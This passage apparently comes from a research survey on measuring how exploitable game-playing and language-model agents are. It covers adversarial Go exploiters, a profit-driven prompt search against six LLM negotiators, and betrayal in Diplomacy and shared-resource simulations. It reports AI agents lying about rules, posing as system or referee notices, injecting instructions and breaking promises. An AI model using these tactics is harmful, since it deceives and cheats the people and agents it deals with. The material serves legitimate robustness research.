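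Those figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, since a copy of either agent would win about half its games against the original. An exploiter that wins 20% or 40% of its games has not shown that either agent is exploitable. The researchers then trained the exploiter against a weaker agent that ran one simulation per move, and raised the number to 10 and so on up to 800. Its win rate rose to around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes this result as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against 800 simulations. Either figure shows a weakness that the first attempt had missed.

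### Beating superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues used a similar method on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their exploiter started with random network weights and trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo as its win rate improved. It learned only from its own turns so that it would not simply imitate KataGo.

The first exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. The exploiter got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

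A second exploiter, trained against the patched version of KataGo, got it to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Without the patch, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this exploiter while using 4,096 *visits* (steps of its search) per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this exploiter took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

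The exploiter is bad at Go overall, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo's network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the exploiter's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The weakness therefore didn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

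### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting up 0.08% of its self-play games with a ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter further against the newer networks, and it began winning again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. First, they alternated for nine rounds between training an exploiter and training KataGo to beat it. Second, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the whole board at once. KataGo's networks at the time combined information from small patches of the board, which might have explained why they misjudged large rings.

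| Program attacked | Defence | Visits per move | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against exploiters | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

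*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that more search reduced the exploiter's win rate against the December 2023 network from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. It also reports that new attacks took more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

A copy of the program would win half its games against the original, so the exploiters' win rates below 50% don't establish a positive exploitability score. They still show a specific flaw, because the exploiters win by capturing rings and otherwise play weak Go.

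Another exploiter won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating board positions then stopped KataGo from making a recapture it needed.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed exploiter was fairly easy. The program that went through nine rounds usually beat every exploiter it had trained against. A developer who checked a patch only with the old exploiter would conclude that it had worked, so each patched agent should be tested against a newly trained exploiter. The transformer program's losses also suggest that the original type of network did not cause the vulnerability. The researchers suspect self-play training itself, because a program gains little by exploring blind spots that its opponent shares.

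The May 2024 network was the latest they attacked. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes continued training through 2025 to fix blind spots, and KataGo's training site lists stronger networks released in March and April 2026. The Go analysis service AI Sensei has since adopted a transformer-based KataGo network and reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. None of this shows how the current networks would do against a new exploiter. According to the training site, its ratings may be slightly inflated because they come only from games between KataGo networks. Games of this kind failed to reveal the ring attack.

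### What the exploiter should maximise

In Go, an exploiter that tries to win is also trying to make the agent lose. When both players can gain, the tester has to choose between training the exploiter to earn as much as possible and training it to hurt the agent. One way to write the choice is to have the exploiter maximise

u_E − λ·u_A

where u_E is the exploiter's payoff, u_A is the agent's, and λ sets how much the exploiter will give up to reduce the agent's payoff. At λ = 0 it cares only about its own earnings.

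An exploiter can be trained to maximise its own payoff minus λ times its partner's. Against tit-for-tat in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, any λ below 1 leads it to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which gives the exploiter 21 and tit-for-tat 18. Any λ above 1 leads it to defect in every round, which gives the exploiter 12 and tit-for-tat 9. At exactly 1, it maximises the difference between the payoffs, which is 3 under both policies. A tester who borrowed that objective from zero-sum games could end up with either policy and report very different losses for the same agent.

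In bargaining, a tester learns almost nothing from an exploiter that maximises harm. If it always offers zero, both P and F end up with nothing and lose the 50 they each get in self-play, even though P accepts any positive share of the 100 units and F accepts only 40 or more. An exploiter that maximises its own payoff distinguishes them, because it gets 49 more than the self-play payoff against P but only 10 more against F. Maximising profit therefore suits tests for lowball partners, while maximising harm suits games where a partner might sabotage the agent even if this lowers its own payoff. Either way, the tester should report both players' payoffs.

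An exploiter that maximises profit may learn to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known last round and a high enough chance of continuing, cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat, so the correct gain is zero. But the measured gain would also be zero if the exploiter failed to find a profitable betrayal that did exist.

A negative gain is easier to interpret. In a game where both players have the same options, the exploiter could always copy the agent and earn the self-play payoff, so a best responder never earns less than that. If a learner gets stuck defecting against tit-for-tat and earns 12 when a copy would earn 20, the search has failed, and the result doesn't show whether tit-for-tat is exploitable.

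### Telling a firm agent from a failed search

The Go experiments show that exploitability tests can give falsely reassuring results. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, three versions of KataGo seemed hard to beat, but the final exploiter beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think the exploiters trained against those versions had got stuck on poor strategies.

Different exploiters can also get very different results against the same agent. One that began from an early checkpoint won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, but its training stalled at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits. The final exploiter from the nine rounds won 42% against the same version at 65,536 visits. A tester who had only the first exploiter might have thought that a moderate amount of search solved the problem.

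Testers should therefore train several exploiters from different starting points. Some could start from random weights, some from a copy of the agent and some from exploiters that beat earlier versions. Reusing an earlier exploiter saves time, but it may lead back to an attack the testers already know. Tseng and colleagues looked for a new attack by starting an exploiter from a checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it found the two-stone trick.

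Martin and Sandholm keep a group of candidate best responses while searching for an equilibrium. They found that if only the best candidate learns, the others may never improve, so they let all the candidates learn and give more weight to those that rank higher. A tester could use the same idea to keep searching for alternatives after one candidate takes an early lead.

Plotting the exploiter's payoff against its training budget also helps. Timbers and colleagues compared two strategies in a small poker game with almost the same exploitability (1.01 and 1), a partly solved equilibrium strategy and one that always folded. The exploiter took longer to learn to beat the equilibrium strategy, which a single final score would not have shown.

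The curve also shows whether more training might help the exploiter. Tseng and colleagues' exploiter from the early checkpoint passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of computation. A tester with much less compute could have missed that weakness. A flat curve is better evidence of firmness than a rising one, though the exploiter may just be stuck.

Testers can check an exploiter by running it against an agent with a known flaw, as Timbers and colleagues did with simple poker players. For bargaining, they could use agent G, which normally refuses offers below 40 units but accepts 10 if its partner claims to have another buyer. An exploiter that never finds this flaw is unlikely to find a similar one in a real negotiator.

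The exploiter also needs enough access to the agent. The search methods above use the probability that the agent's policy assigns to each move. If an agent returns only its chosen move, Timbers and colleagues suggest querying it repeatedly or training another network to imitate it. This may weaken the exploiter, but whatever it earns against the real agent is still evidence of how exploitable the agent is. The agent can also be a frozen language model, and a tester without the budget to train against one can search over prompts for the opponent instead.

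Some searches do not use a trained opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for a varied set of game situations in which an agent plays badly. It needs no training and works with any type of agent, so it is an easy way to find weak spots. To exploit a weak spot, however, a partner must also be able to steer the agent into that situation and profit from it.

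## Opponents found by searching prompts for profit

Searching over a language-model opponent's instructions takes far less computation than training an exploiter by reinforcement learning, the method researchers used for poker and Go. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of search against six language models in *Profit is the Red Team* (March 2026). In their bargaining game, an opponent with ordinary instructions split the gains about evenly with every model. Against opponents found by the search, all six models lost money on average, though they could have refused to deal and lost nothing.

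### The search loop

The search adapts Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. In the original, another language model judges how well each attempt worked. Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with the opponent's profit, so the search looks for

φ* = argmax_φ E[s(φ, π)]

where π is the target's fixed policy, φ is the opponent's instructions, s is what the opponent earns in one episode (a complete game), and E is the average over episodes. It works as follows:

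1. A language model writes three variants of each prompt in the current pool.
2. Each variant plays several episodes against the target.
3. The program ranks the variants by the opponent's average profit and keeps the best four.
4. These four become the new pool. After five rounds, the search returns the most profitable prompt.

If the search starts with four or fewer prompts, it tries at most 60 variants. It selects variants only by profit, regardless of whether the opponent lies or makes honest offers.

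GPT-5.2 played the opponent against every target. Its starting prompt gave the rules, its private value and an instruction to maximise its own payoff. The search could change how the opponent talked but not the format of its moves. Wang and colleagues then ran 20 new episodes with the original opponent and 20 with the best one the search found.

### Four games and their results

In each game, the players take up to ten alternating turns, in which they can send messages and make moves.

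- *Ultimatum bargaining:* The players divide 100 units, and each has a private cost of 30. Either can propose a split. Without a deal, both get zero.
- *Bilateral trade:* This is the trade between a buyer who values a good at 80 and a seller whose cost is 40. The opponent is the buyer.
- *First-price auction:* An item is worth 30 to each player. Both submit one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid.
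- *Provision-point game:* A project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. Both privately commit money, which they get back if the total falls short of 100.

The table shows the opponent's average surplus before and after the search.

| Target | Ultimatum | Trade | Auction | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.00 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 12.2 → 29.15 | 14.5 → 70.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.45 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 14.49 → 20.49 | 21.0 → 45.50 |
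| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.85 | 24.55 → 48.50 | 6.8 → 24.05 | 17.25 → 39.00 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.25 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 9.15 → 27.60 | 16.0 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.40 | 19.68 → 40.50 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.75 → 30.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.10 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 7.62 → 16.80 | 16.5 → 31.30 |

In every game but the auction, the players can gain at most 40 between them, so if the opponent averages more than 40, the target would have done better on average by walking away. GPT-OSS-120B did worst, accepting a 95–5 split in every ultimatum episode and paying the full 100 in every project game for something worth 70 to it.

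The auction has no such threshold, because the loser pays nothing. But an opponent that earned 29.15 must have won an item worth 30 for less than 1 on average, so GPT-OSS-120B hardly bid.

Wang and colleagues print a 95% interval beside each increase, but the intervals match the opponent's final surplus. For Kimi-K2 in the ultimatum game, the increase is 21.15, but the interval is 40.99 to 43.81, which contains the final surplus of 42.40. The main finding holds despite this mistake, because the lower end of the interval is above the opponent's original average in all 24 pairings.

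Twenty episodes are enough to detect effects this large but can miss rarer failures. A failure that occurs in a tenth of episodes has a 12% chance of never appearing in a run of 20. The figures are also lower bounds, because they come from only one optimised opponent for each target and game.

### What GPT-5.2's average hides

GPT-5.2 looks like the firmest of the six in the ultimatum game, because the opponent earned least against it, an average of 39.10. But in a separate set of results, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 averaged −13.10 against the optimised opponent. If both figures describe the same play, the two sides earned a combined average of 39.10 − 13.10 = 26. Their combined earnings are always 40 with a deal and zero without one, so they must have reached a deal in 26/40 = 65% of episodes, or 13 out of 20.

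The printed interval supports this, because an opponent that earned about 60 in 13 episodes and nothing in the other seven would have an interval of about ±13.8, which is what the paper gives. For the other five models, the two averages add up to exactly 40, so they made a deal every time.

In its 13 deals, GPT-5.2 lost about 20 units on average, more than MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.6 or Kimi-K2 lost per deal. It did better than some of them overall only because it refused a third of the time. Kimi-K2 ranks best by the agent's loss, with an average of 2.40, while GPT-5.2 ranks best by the partner's gain.

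GPT-5.2 also played the opponent, so its original games were close to self-play, and the split was almost exactly even. Changing only the prompt of one copy gave the other an average loss of 13.

### Tactics the search settled on

To identify the opponents' tactics, Wang and colleagues grouped the opponents' messages by wording and had a language model name the groups. Many were common negotiating tactics, such as extreme opening offers, false deadlines, invented budget limits and questions meant to find the other side's lowest price. In the auction, some opponents proposed that both players bid low, but then bid higher themselves.

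Other messages misrepresented the rules of the game. Some misstated which player would receive which share or which bids were valid. Others were made to look like official notices and threatened penalties for further haggling.

Wang and colleagues write that the opponents did not mainly rely on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the target in text it should treat only as information. Yet their labels include prompt injection or instruction hijacking in all four games. They don't report how much profit each tactic earned, so we can't tell which mattered most. Human designers have found the same weakness. MIT Sloan describes a successful entry in its AI negotiation contest that posed as a system instruction to make other agents reveal their private information.

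### Hard bargaining and lies about the rules

A hard bargainer makes steep demands, conceals its limit and may bluff about its alternatives. An agent can protect itself by comparing each offer with its outside option and refusing bad ones. A lie about the rules makes that comparison unreliable. Agent F, which refuses anything below 40 units, would still accept 5 if the partner convinced it that the shares were reversed and that F would get 95. Making F firmer would not help, because F would no longer think the offer was low.

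The ultimatum results can be used to roughly separate the two. An opponent can't earn more than 40 through hard bargaining alone if the target understands the payoffs and acts in its own interest, because that target would refuse any share below its cost of 30. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the search raised the opponent's surplus from 20.5 to 65. Hard bargaining could account for at most 19.5 of that increase. The other 25 required the target to misunderstand the game or act against its own interest. An opponent that earns less than 40 may still have been dishonest.

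Models rarely make this kind of mistake with ordinary opponents. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 language models through business-school negotiations against each other and found that they respected their outside options 95% to 100% of the time. It first screened out models that failed at this, so these figures overstate how well language models do in general. Even so, GPT-OSS-120B's losses in all 20 episodes are far more than ordinary carelessness would explain.

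PieArena also shows that a model can bluff without any prompt search. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in negotiations over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price haggling leaves more room for claims that nobody can check.

Wang and colleagues count any behaviour that reliably worsens the target's outcome as a successful attack. That makes sense for a security test, since the user loses the same money however the attack works. But a developer fixing the agent needs to know which weakness the opponent used. An agent that gives in to hard bargaining needs to judge better when to refuse, while one that believes false rules needs to check them against a source the partner can't alter.

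Benchmark designers can also specify which lies a game allows. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) includes a market in which either side may misrepresent things such as the product's quality. An agent that believes a false claim in that market has failed part of the task. Wang's games, by contrast, have no stated rule that lets a player pose as the referee.

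### Taking the messages away

Removing the talk is a more direct way to separate it from hard offers. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) did this in *Used Car Salesbots?* with opponents trained by reinforcement learning. In each of up to six rounds, a buyer and a seller both name a price and send a message. They trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The researchers trained the model Qwen3-8B in one role, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus, while an untrained copy played the other.

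When the trained side knew the other side's limit, training moved prices in its favour by 35% to 47% of the surplus. One trained seller got an average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average, much as Wang's targets did. Honesty also fell, by up to 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4, although nothing in the reward encouraged lying.

Without messages, the trained buyer's price advantage fell from 22% of the surplus to 1%. The trained seller kept its price advantage, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the buyer had learned to exploit the text channel, while the seller had learned to make aggressive offers. The drop in deals suggests that the seller also needed messages to get those offers accepted.

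An agent can lose to an opponent that doesn't lie. After joint training in both roles, one model sent much the same bland pleasantries as before but demanded prices beyond the other side's limit. These results all come from a single small model that wasn't allowed to reason before answering, so stronger targets may respond differently. The earlier study *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer that also learned to open aggressively when trained against a fixed language-model seller.

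Nobody seems to have repeated Wang's prompt search without messages. In the auction, an opponent could then only bid, so the comparison would show how much of the gain came from messages.

### Thirty thousand strategies without a search for the best

Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, asked a language model to turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining strategies for a buyer of coffee beans. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer. In 1,000 games between copies of GPT-5.1 without these strategies, neither side made a loss. When the buyer used them, GPT-5.1 sold at a loss in 0.5% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

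These rates are averages over a whole pool, so they aren't directly comparable with Wang's much higher results. If one strategy in 200 always worked and the others never did, the average would be 0.5%, but a search for profit would find the one that worked, with a success rate of 100%. Huang and colleagues don't say how concentrated the losses were, so their figures can't show how well GPT-5.1 would resist its worst opponent.

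The two studies also differ on which tactics work. Huang and colleagues saw models hold firm against extreme opening offers and appeals to authority but give way to absurd stories, such as an invented treaty that capped prices. They think safety training covers the familiar tactics and misses the strange ones. Wang's search found opening offers and claims of authority that worked. This may be because the search could adjust the wording to each target, and its false officials claimed authority over the game itself.

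### Whether selection produced the deception

Wang and colleagues say that the opponents discovered deceptive tactics without being explicitly told to use them. The search may have kept those tactics because they raised profit, but the model that rewrote the prompts could also have introduced them regardless of profit.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had agents answer arithmetic questions and replaced the prompts of bankrupt agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts. When the market charged for every token (a small unit of text), accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though the market did not price accuracy. Selecting for one trait can therefore change another. As a check, the researchers also ran a control group in which they chose the survivors at random. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which might be chance, since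 there were only ten runs, but might also mean that rewriting alone changes behaviour.

Wang's study has no such control, and one would be useful because models may deceive even without the search. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had six models bid for contracts, and they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids without having permission to deceive. Running Wang's search with randomly chosen survivors would show how much deception the rewriting adds. The result would not change how exploitable the targets are, because the prompts work regardless of their origin.

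### Hardening with rules from past losses

Wang and colleagues also used the lost games to defend the targets. They selected the episodes in which a target ended below zero or, in the auction, the opponent earned at least 25. The target model read these episodes and wrote a short list of lessons, which the researchers put at the start of its prompt. The table gives each target's average surplus in the ultimatum game against the optimised opponent.

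| Target | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

Every model now does better than walking away, but each gets less than half of the 20 units an even split would give it. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the hardened models made a deal. An average of 5 could come from accepting 35 units every time, or from splitting evenly in a quarter of episodes and refusing a deal in the rest. So the rules may have taught the models to bargain, or just to refuse more often.

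The intervals for these improvements look too narrow. GLM-4.6's improvement has a margin of ±0.72, although the opponent's surplus against GLM-4.6 before hardening had a margin of ±4.65. For most models the gains are large enough that this hardly matters, but the exact figures are less trustworthy.

A more serious limit is that the hardened models faced the same opponent whose attacks had supplied the lessons. The Go programs had also learned to beat the exploiters they trained against, and then lost to new ones. A prompt search may teach especially narrow lessons. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that a prompt optimiser made Qwen3-8B stronger at tic-tac-toe but reduced the number of different games it played, out of 200 against a simple scripted player, from 96 to 6. An opponent that keeps repeating one successful trick will win many games but give the target few separate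 lessons. Several independent searches would give the target more to learn from.

Wang and colleagues propose searching for a new opponent after every round of hardening. They report, without giving figures, that in preliminary tests of this approach the hardened models held up well in most settings, but a minority of settings needed more rounds of attack and defence.

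## Partners that cooperate first and attack later

Most of the exploiters described so far press for an advantage within a few moves. In a long game with several players, an exploiter can keep its promises until the others have given up their defences, and then attack. Whether the attacker benefits depends partly on the other players, who can help the victim or do nothing.

### Why disarming pays

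Standard Diplomacy is a seven-player board game. In spring and autumn, players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. In winter, players who have gained centres can build units, and those who have lost centres must remove units. The first player to hold 18 of the 34 centres wins.

Welfare Diplomacy, the 2023 variant by Mukobi and colleagues, changes the scoring so that after each winter, players earn one point for every centre they own beyond the number of units they keep. The game ends after a fixed number of years, usually ten in the experiments. Players try to collect as many points as they can, and nobody wins outright.

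A player with five centres and five units therefore earns nothing that year, while a player with five centres and no units earns 5 points. But an enemy unit can move into an undefended centre, and a player without units cannot respond until the next winter, when it can build again.

Suppose lasting peace would give a player 5 points a year, or 50 over ten years. A traitor keeps the peace for three years and earns 15. It then spends three years fully armed, earning nothing, and disbands with 11 centres, which earn it 44 points in the last four years. Its total is 59, which is 9 more than it would have earned by keeping the peace. If the others had held it to six centres, it would have finished with only 39. They can therefore deter an attack by keeping the conquest small or slow, even if they lose some centres.

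### Measuring welfare and exploitability

For self-play, Mukobi and colleagues use *Nash welfare*, the product of all seven players' average points per year. They report its seventh root, which is on the same scale as one player's score. The best result comes from splitting the centres as evenly as possible and disbanding every unit in the first year. Six players then earn 5 points a year and one earns 4, which gives a root of 4.84. If one player had ten centres and the others four each, the total would be the same but the root would fall to 4.56. Unlike efficiency, Nash welfare drops when the centres are split less evenly.

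GPT-4, the top scorer, and Claude 2.0 both beat a policy that moves at random, but many of the other models did not.

The measure of exploitability allows for several exploiters acting at once:

E = max over coalitions C of { min over members i of C of [uᵢ(exploiting) − uᵢ(self-play)] }

The square brackets hold a member's gain, which is what it earns per year as an exploiter minus what the same country earns in self-play. The formula takes the smallest gain within each coalition, then the largest of these across all the coalitions tested. If one pair gains 6 and 1 while another gains 3 and 2, the score is 2. Using the smallest gain makes sense because a member that lost by joining would have no reason to take part. With a single exploiter, the formula gives that exploiter's gain.

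Mukobi and colleagues tested five countries as lone exploiters and five of the 21 possible pairs. They chose pairs that do not share a border because they did not expect the exploiters to coordinate their moves well.

### Three years of peace

The exploiter follows a fixed schedule:

1. It plays exactly like the GPT-4 agent until the other players have ten or fewer units between them or three years have passed, whichever comes first.
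2. It switches to a policy that learned standard Diplomacy by reinforcement learning, and starts capturing centres.
3. Once an exploiter holds more than ten centres, or two years remain, it goes back to playing like the GPT-4 agent, disbands its units and collects points.

The researchers had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, which worked much less well.

A single exploiter was able to profit. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map, but the measured exploitability fell because they had to share the territory and the formula counts only the less successful exploiter's gain. For example, if a lone exploiter gained 6 points a year and a pair gained 5 and 3, the pair would gain more in total, but the score would drop from 6 to 3.

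The agents' messages and private reasoning show how they kept trusting their attackers. In one game, Germany, the exploiter, captured one of England's home centres. England had no units left but still counted Germany among the powers upholding their non-aggression pacts. France had a single unit when Germany built three new ones, but it only told Germany that it was glad of their peaceful coexistence. Austria recognised the aggression, and then disbanded its last unit to earn more points.

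In another game, France and Russia were the exploiters. Germany reasoned that its alliances would counter any attack, but never arranged a joint defence. Turkey lost every centre to Russia but remained "optimistic about our collective commitment to peace and welfare". Better threat detection might have helped England and Turkey, but Austria and Germany had noticed the danger and failed to act on it.

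The size of the exploiters' gains is uncertain. Most games used more than three million tokens, so the researchers ran only five self-play games per condition and one game for each set of exploiters. Their error bars reflect only the variation in self-play, so they understate the uncertainty. Picking the best of five single games also favours a lucky exploiter. The researchers set the schedule by hand, though, and an exploiter with better timing might have earned more.

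### Broken promises in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this test with current models. Several studies since 2025 have looked at whether newer models do what they said they would do, which is a related but different question.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play standard Diplomacy as France and used GPT-4o to judge whether they kept their promises. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The four models tested broke between 19% and 49% of their non-aggression promises, and between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's units. Some of these were probably mistakes, because the judge counted failures to act as broken promises and models often got support orders wrong. Standard Diplomacy also has only one winner, so alliances have to end eventually.

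An exploiter may also be able to win back trust. In a separate experiment where every other power started out hostile to Turkey, apologising or lying won over more of them than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. However, one small model, Mistral-Small, played all of Turkey's opponents.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how promise-breaking changes over time. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose one. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

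Promise-breaking usually started in the first round and then held steady or declined. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round but only 6% in the next. Deception rose only for GPT-5.2, in a game where at least one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It broke 10% of its promises in the first round and at least a third by the fifth. Only 4.5% of its broken promises in that game matched an earlier private plan, so its deception looks more like opportunism than long-planned betrayal.

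In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as commitments and others did not, which produced payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A broken promise isn't always exploitation, though. Llama 4 Maverick agents announced that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off.

The evidence that models hide preparations for an attack is weaker. In the two-player war game of *Age of LLM* (2026), models announced 41% of their tank production but only 14% of their silo building, which was the decisive build-up. They may have been hiding the silos or just not have mentioned them.

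In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a conquest game with private, non-binding deals and found that people were significantly less reliable partners than language-model agents. Tests that use only language models as partners may therefore understate the risk of betrayal. The agents also accepted deals without a counteroffer 68% of the time, compared with 56% for people.

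### A greedy newcomer

An exploiter can also join a group that already cooperates. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GovSim, a simulation of shared resources. In its fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish remaining after each month's catch double, up to that limit. Five agents can each catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If they catch more than 50 tonnes in total, the stock shrinks, and if the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. Versions with a pasture and a polluted river work the same way.

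Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined. The fifth was instructed to maximise its own profit and had no information about the earlier months.

| Measure | Without the newcomer | With the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average amount collected per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
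| Efficiency | 55.0% | 31.3% |
| Equality (100 means equal shares) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The survival rate fell from eight of 15 runs to five of 15, but with only five runs in each of three scenarios, this could be chance. The drop in equality doesn't show that the newcomer came out ahead, because the newcomer had missed three months of harvests. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large amount on arrival, and the others persuaded it to take less. Persuasion was the only targeted response they had, since overfishing in retaliation would have hurt everyone.

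In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) used newer models and more varied attackers. One of the four agents followed a plan that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and then revised every round. Some plans were openly greedy, while others had the agent make promises it meant to break. Groups of cooperative GPT-5-mini agents kept the resource going for all 12 rounds, but with one uncooperative member it lasted six on average. With GPT-4.1-mini, it fell from 12 rounds to 5.2. The resource lasted longer with an agent that made false promises than with an openly greedy one.

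These attackers did a lot of damage, but they weren't necessarily good exploiters. Cooperative GPT-5-mini agents collected 120 units each, or 10 a round. If three agents kept taking 10 a round, a fourth that took 25 would exhaust the resource in the fourth round and collect at most 100. If it took 20 instead, the resource could last all 12 rounds and it would collect 240. A test that measures only survival would miss this more profitable partner.

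### Why deterrence takes a group

Mukobi and colleagues use a simplified version of their game to show when players need each other's help. Each of at least six players starts with one unit in a home centre and moves it to a neighbouring neutral centre, which blocks the only route to the player's home. The players then disband their units in an agreed year. Over ten years, each player earns 20 points if they all disband in the first winter and 11 if they wait until the last.

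If players wait to disband their units, each can protect itself, because in Diplomacy a unit needs support from another to force a defender out. If they disband early, a traitor can rebuild and occupy empty centres, and the others have to rebuild and fight together. In one position from the proof, it takes three units to dislodge a traitor's supported unit. Those units may belong to three different players, who must all give matching orders in the same turn. So the more profitable peace, in which players disband early, requires a coordinated defence as well as individual firmness.

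The threat fails if the players agree to disband two years before the end, because a traitor can then profit before the others have time to retaliate. Slow retaliation can also encourage further attacks. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes a two-player experiment in which an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign of patience and defected again. A group that has to agree on a response first may retaliate even more slowly.

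Punishment also costs the punisher, so each member would rather leave it to someone else. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, analyse a game in which five players can each put 1 unit into a pool, which triples and is shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so contributing costs it 0.4. If *m* other players each fine a non-contributor δ, contributing pays when

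m·δ > 0.4

If all four other players punish, any fine above 0.1 is enough to deter the offender, but a lone punisher would need a fine above 0.4. If each fine is 0.15, at least three players must punish. One or two punishers would lower their own payoffs without giving the offender a reason to change.

Tang and colleagues train agents to punish worse offences more heavily and to punish less often when punishment hasn't reduced defection. Punishing less often keeps the agents from wasting resources, but a stubborn exploiter could ignore the early fines until the others gave up punishing it.

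*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets GovSim agents write their own rules and fine or exile members who overfish. When fish were plentiful, these formal powers raised the whole group's survival rate by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to support everyone.

But agents can misuse such powers. The review *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents were told to be bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all of them cheated, and they punished those who had punished cheating. In another experiment, Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources, while Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher.

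*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) also reports that misaligned models found ways to abuse enforcement systems. The most robust system tested pooled evidence over several rounds and increased reputation penalties for repeated offences. The paper's simulations divide agents into good and bad ones, so they do not show how well the system would handle an agent that behaves well for a long time before it attacks.

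## Agents trained to cooperate and resist exploitation

Tit-for-tat works in the prisoner's dilemma because every move is plainly either cooperation or defection. Most games are less clear. In Coins, an agent takes hundreds of steps around a grid, and a single step rarely amounts to a betrayal. The conditional agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich built for Coins in 2018 gets around this by counting what its partner gains instead of classifying its moves. They call the method *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, or amTFT. ("Markov" refers to games in which the next state depends only on the current state and the players' moves.)

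### An account of the partner's gains

The agent first learns two policies in self-play. For the cooperative policy, each copy's reward is the sum of both scores. For the safe policy, each copy's reward is only its own score, so in Coins both learn to grab every coin they can reach.

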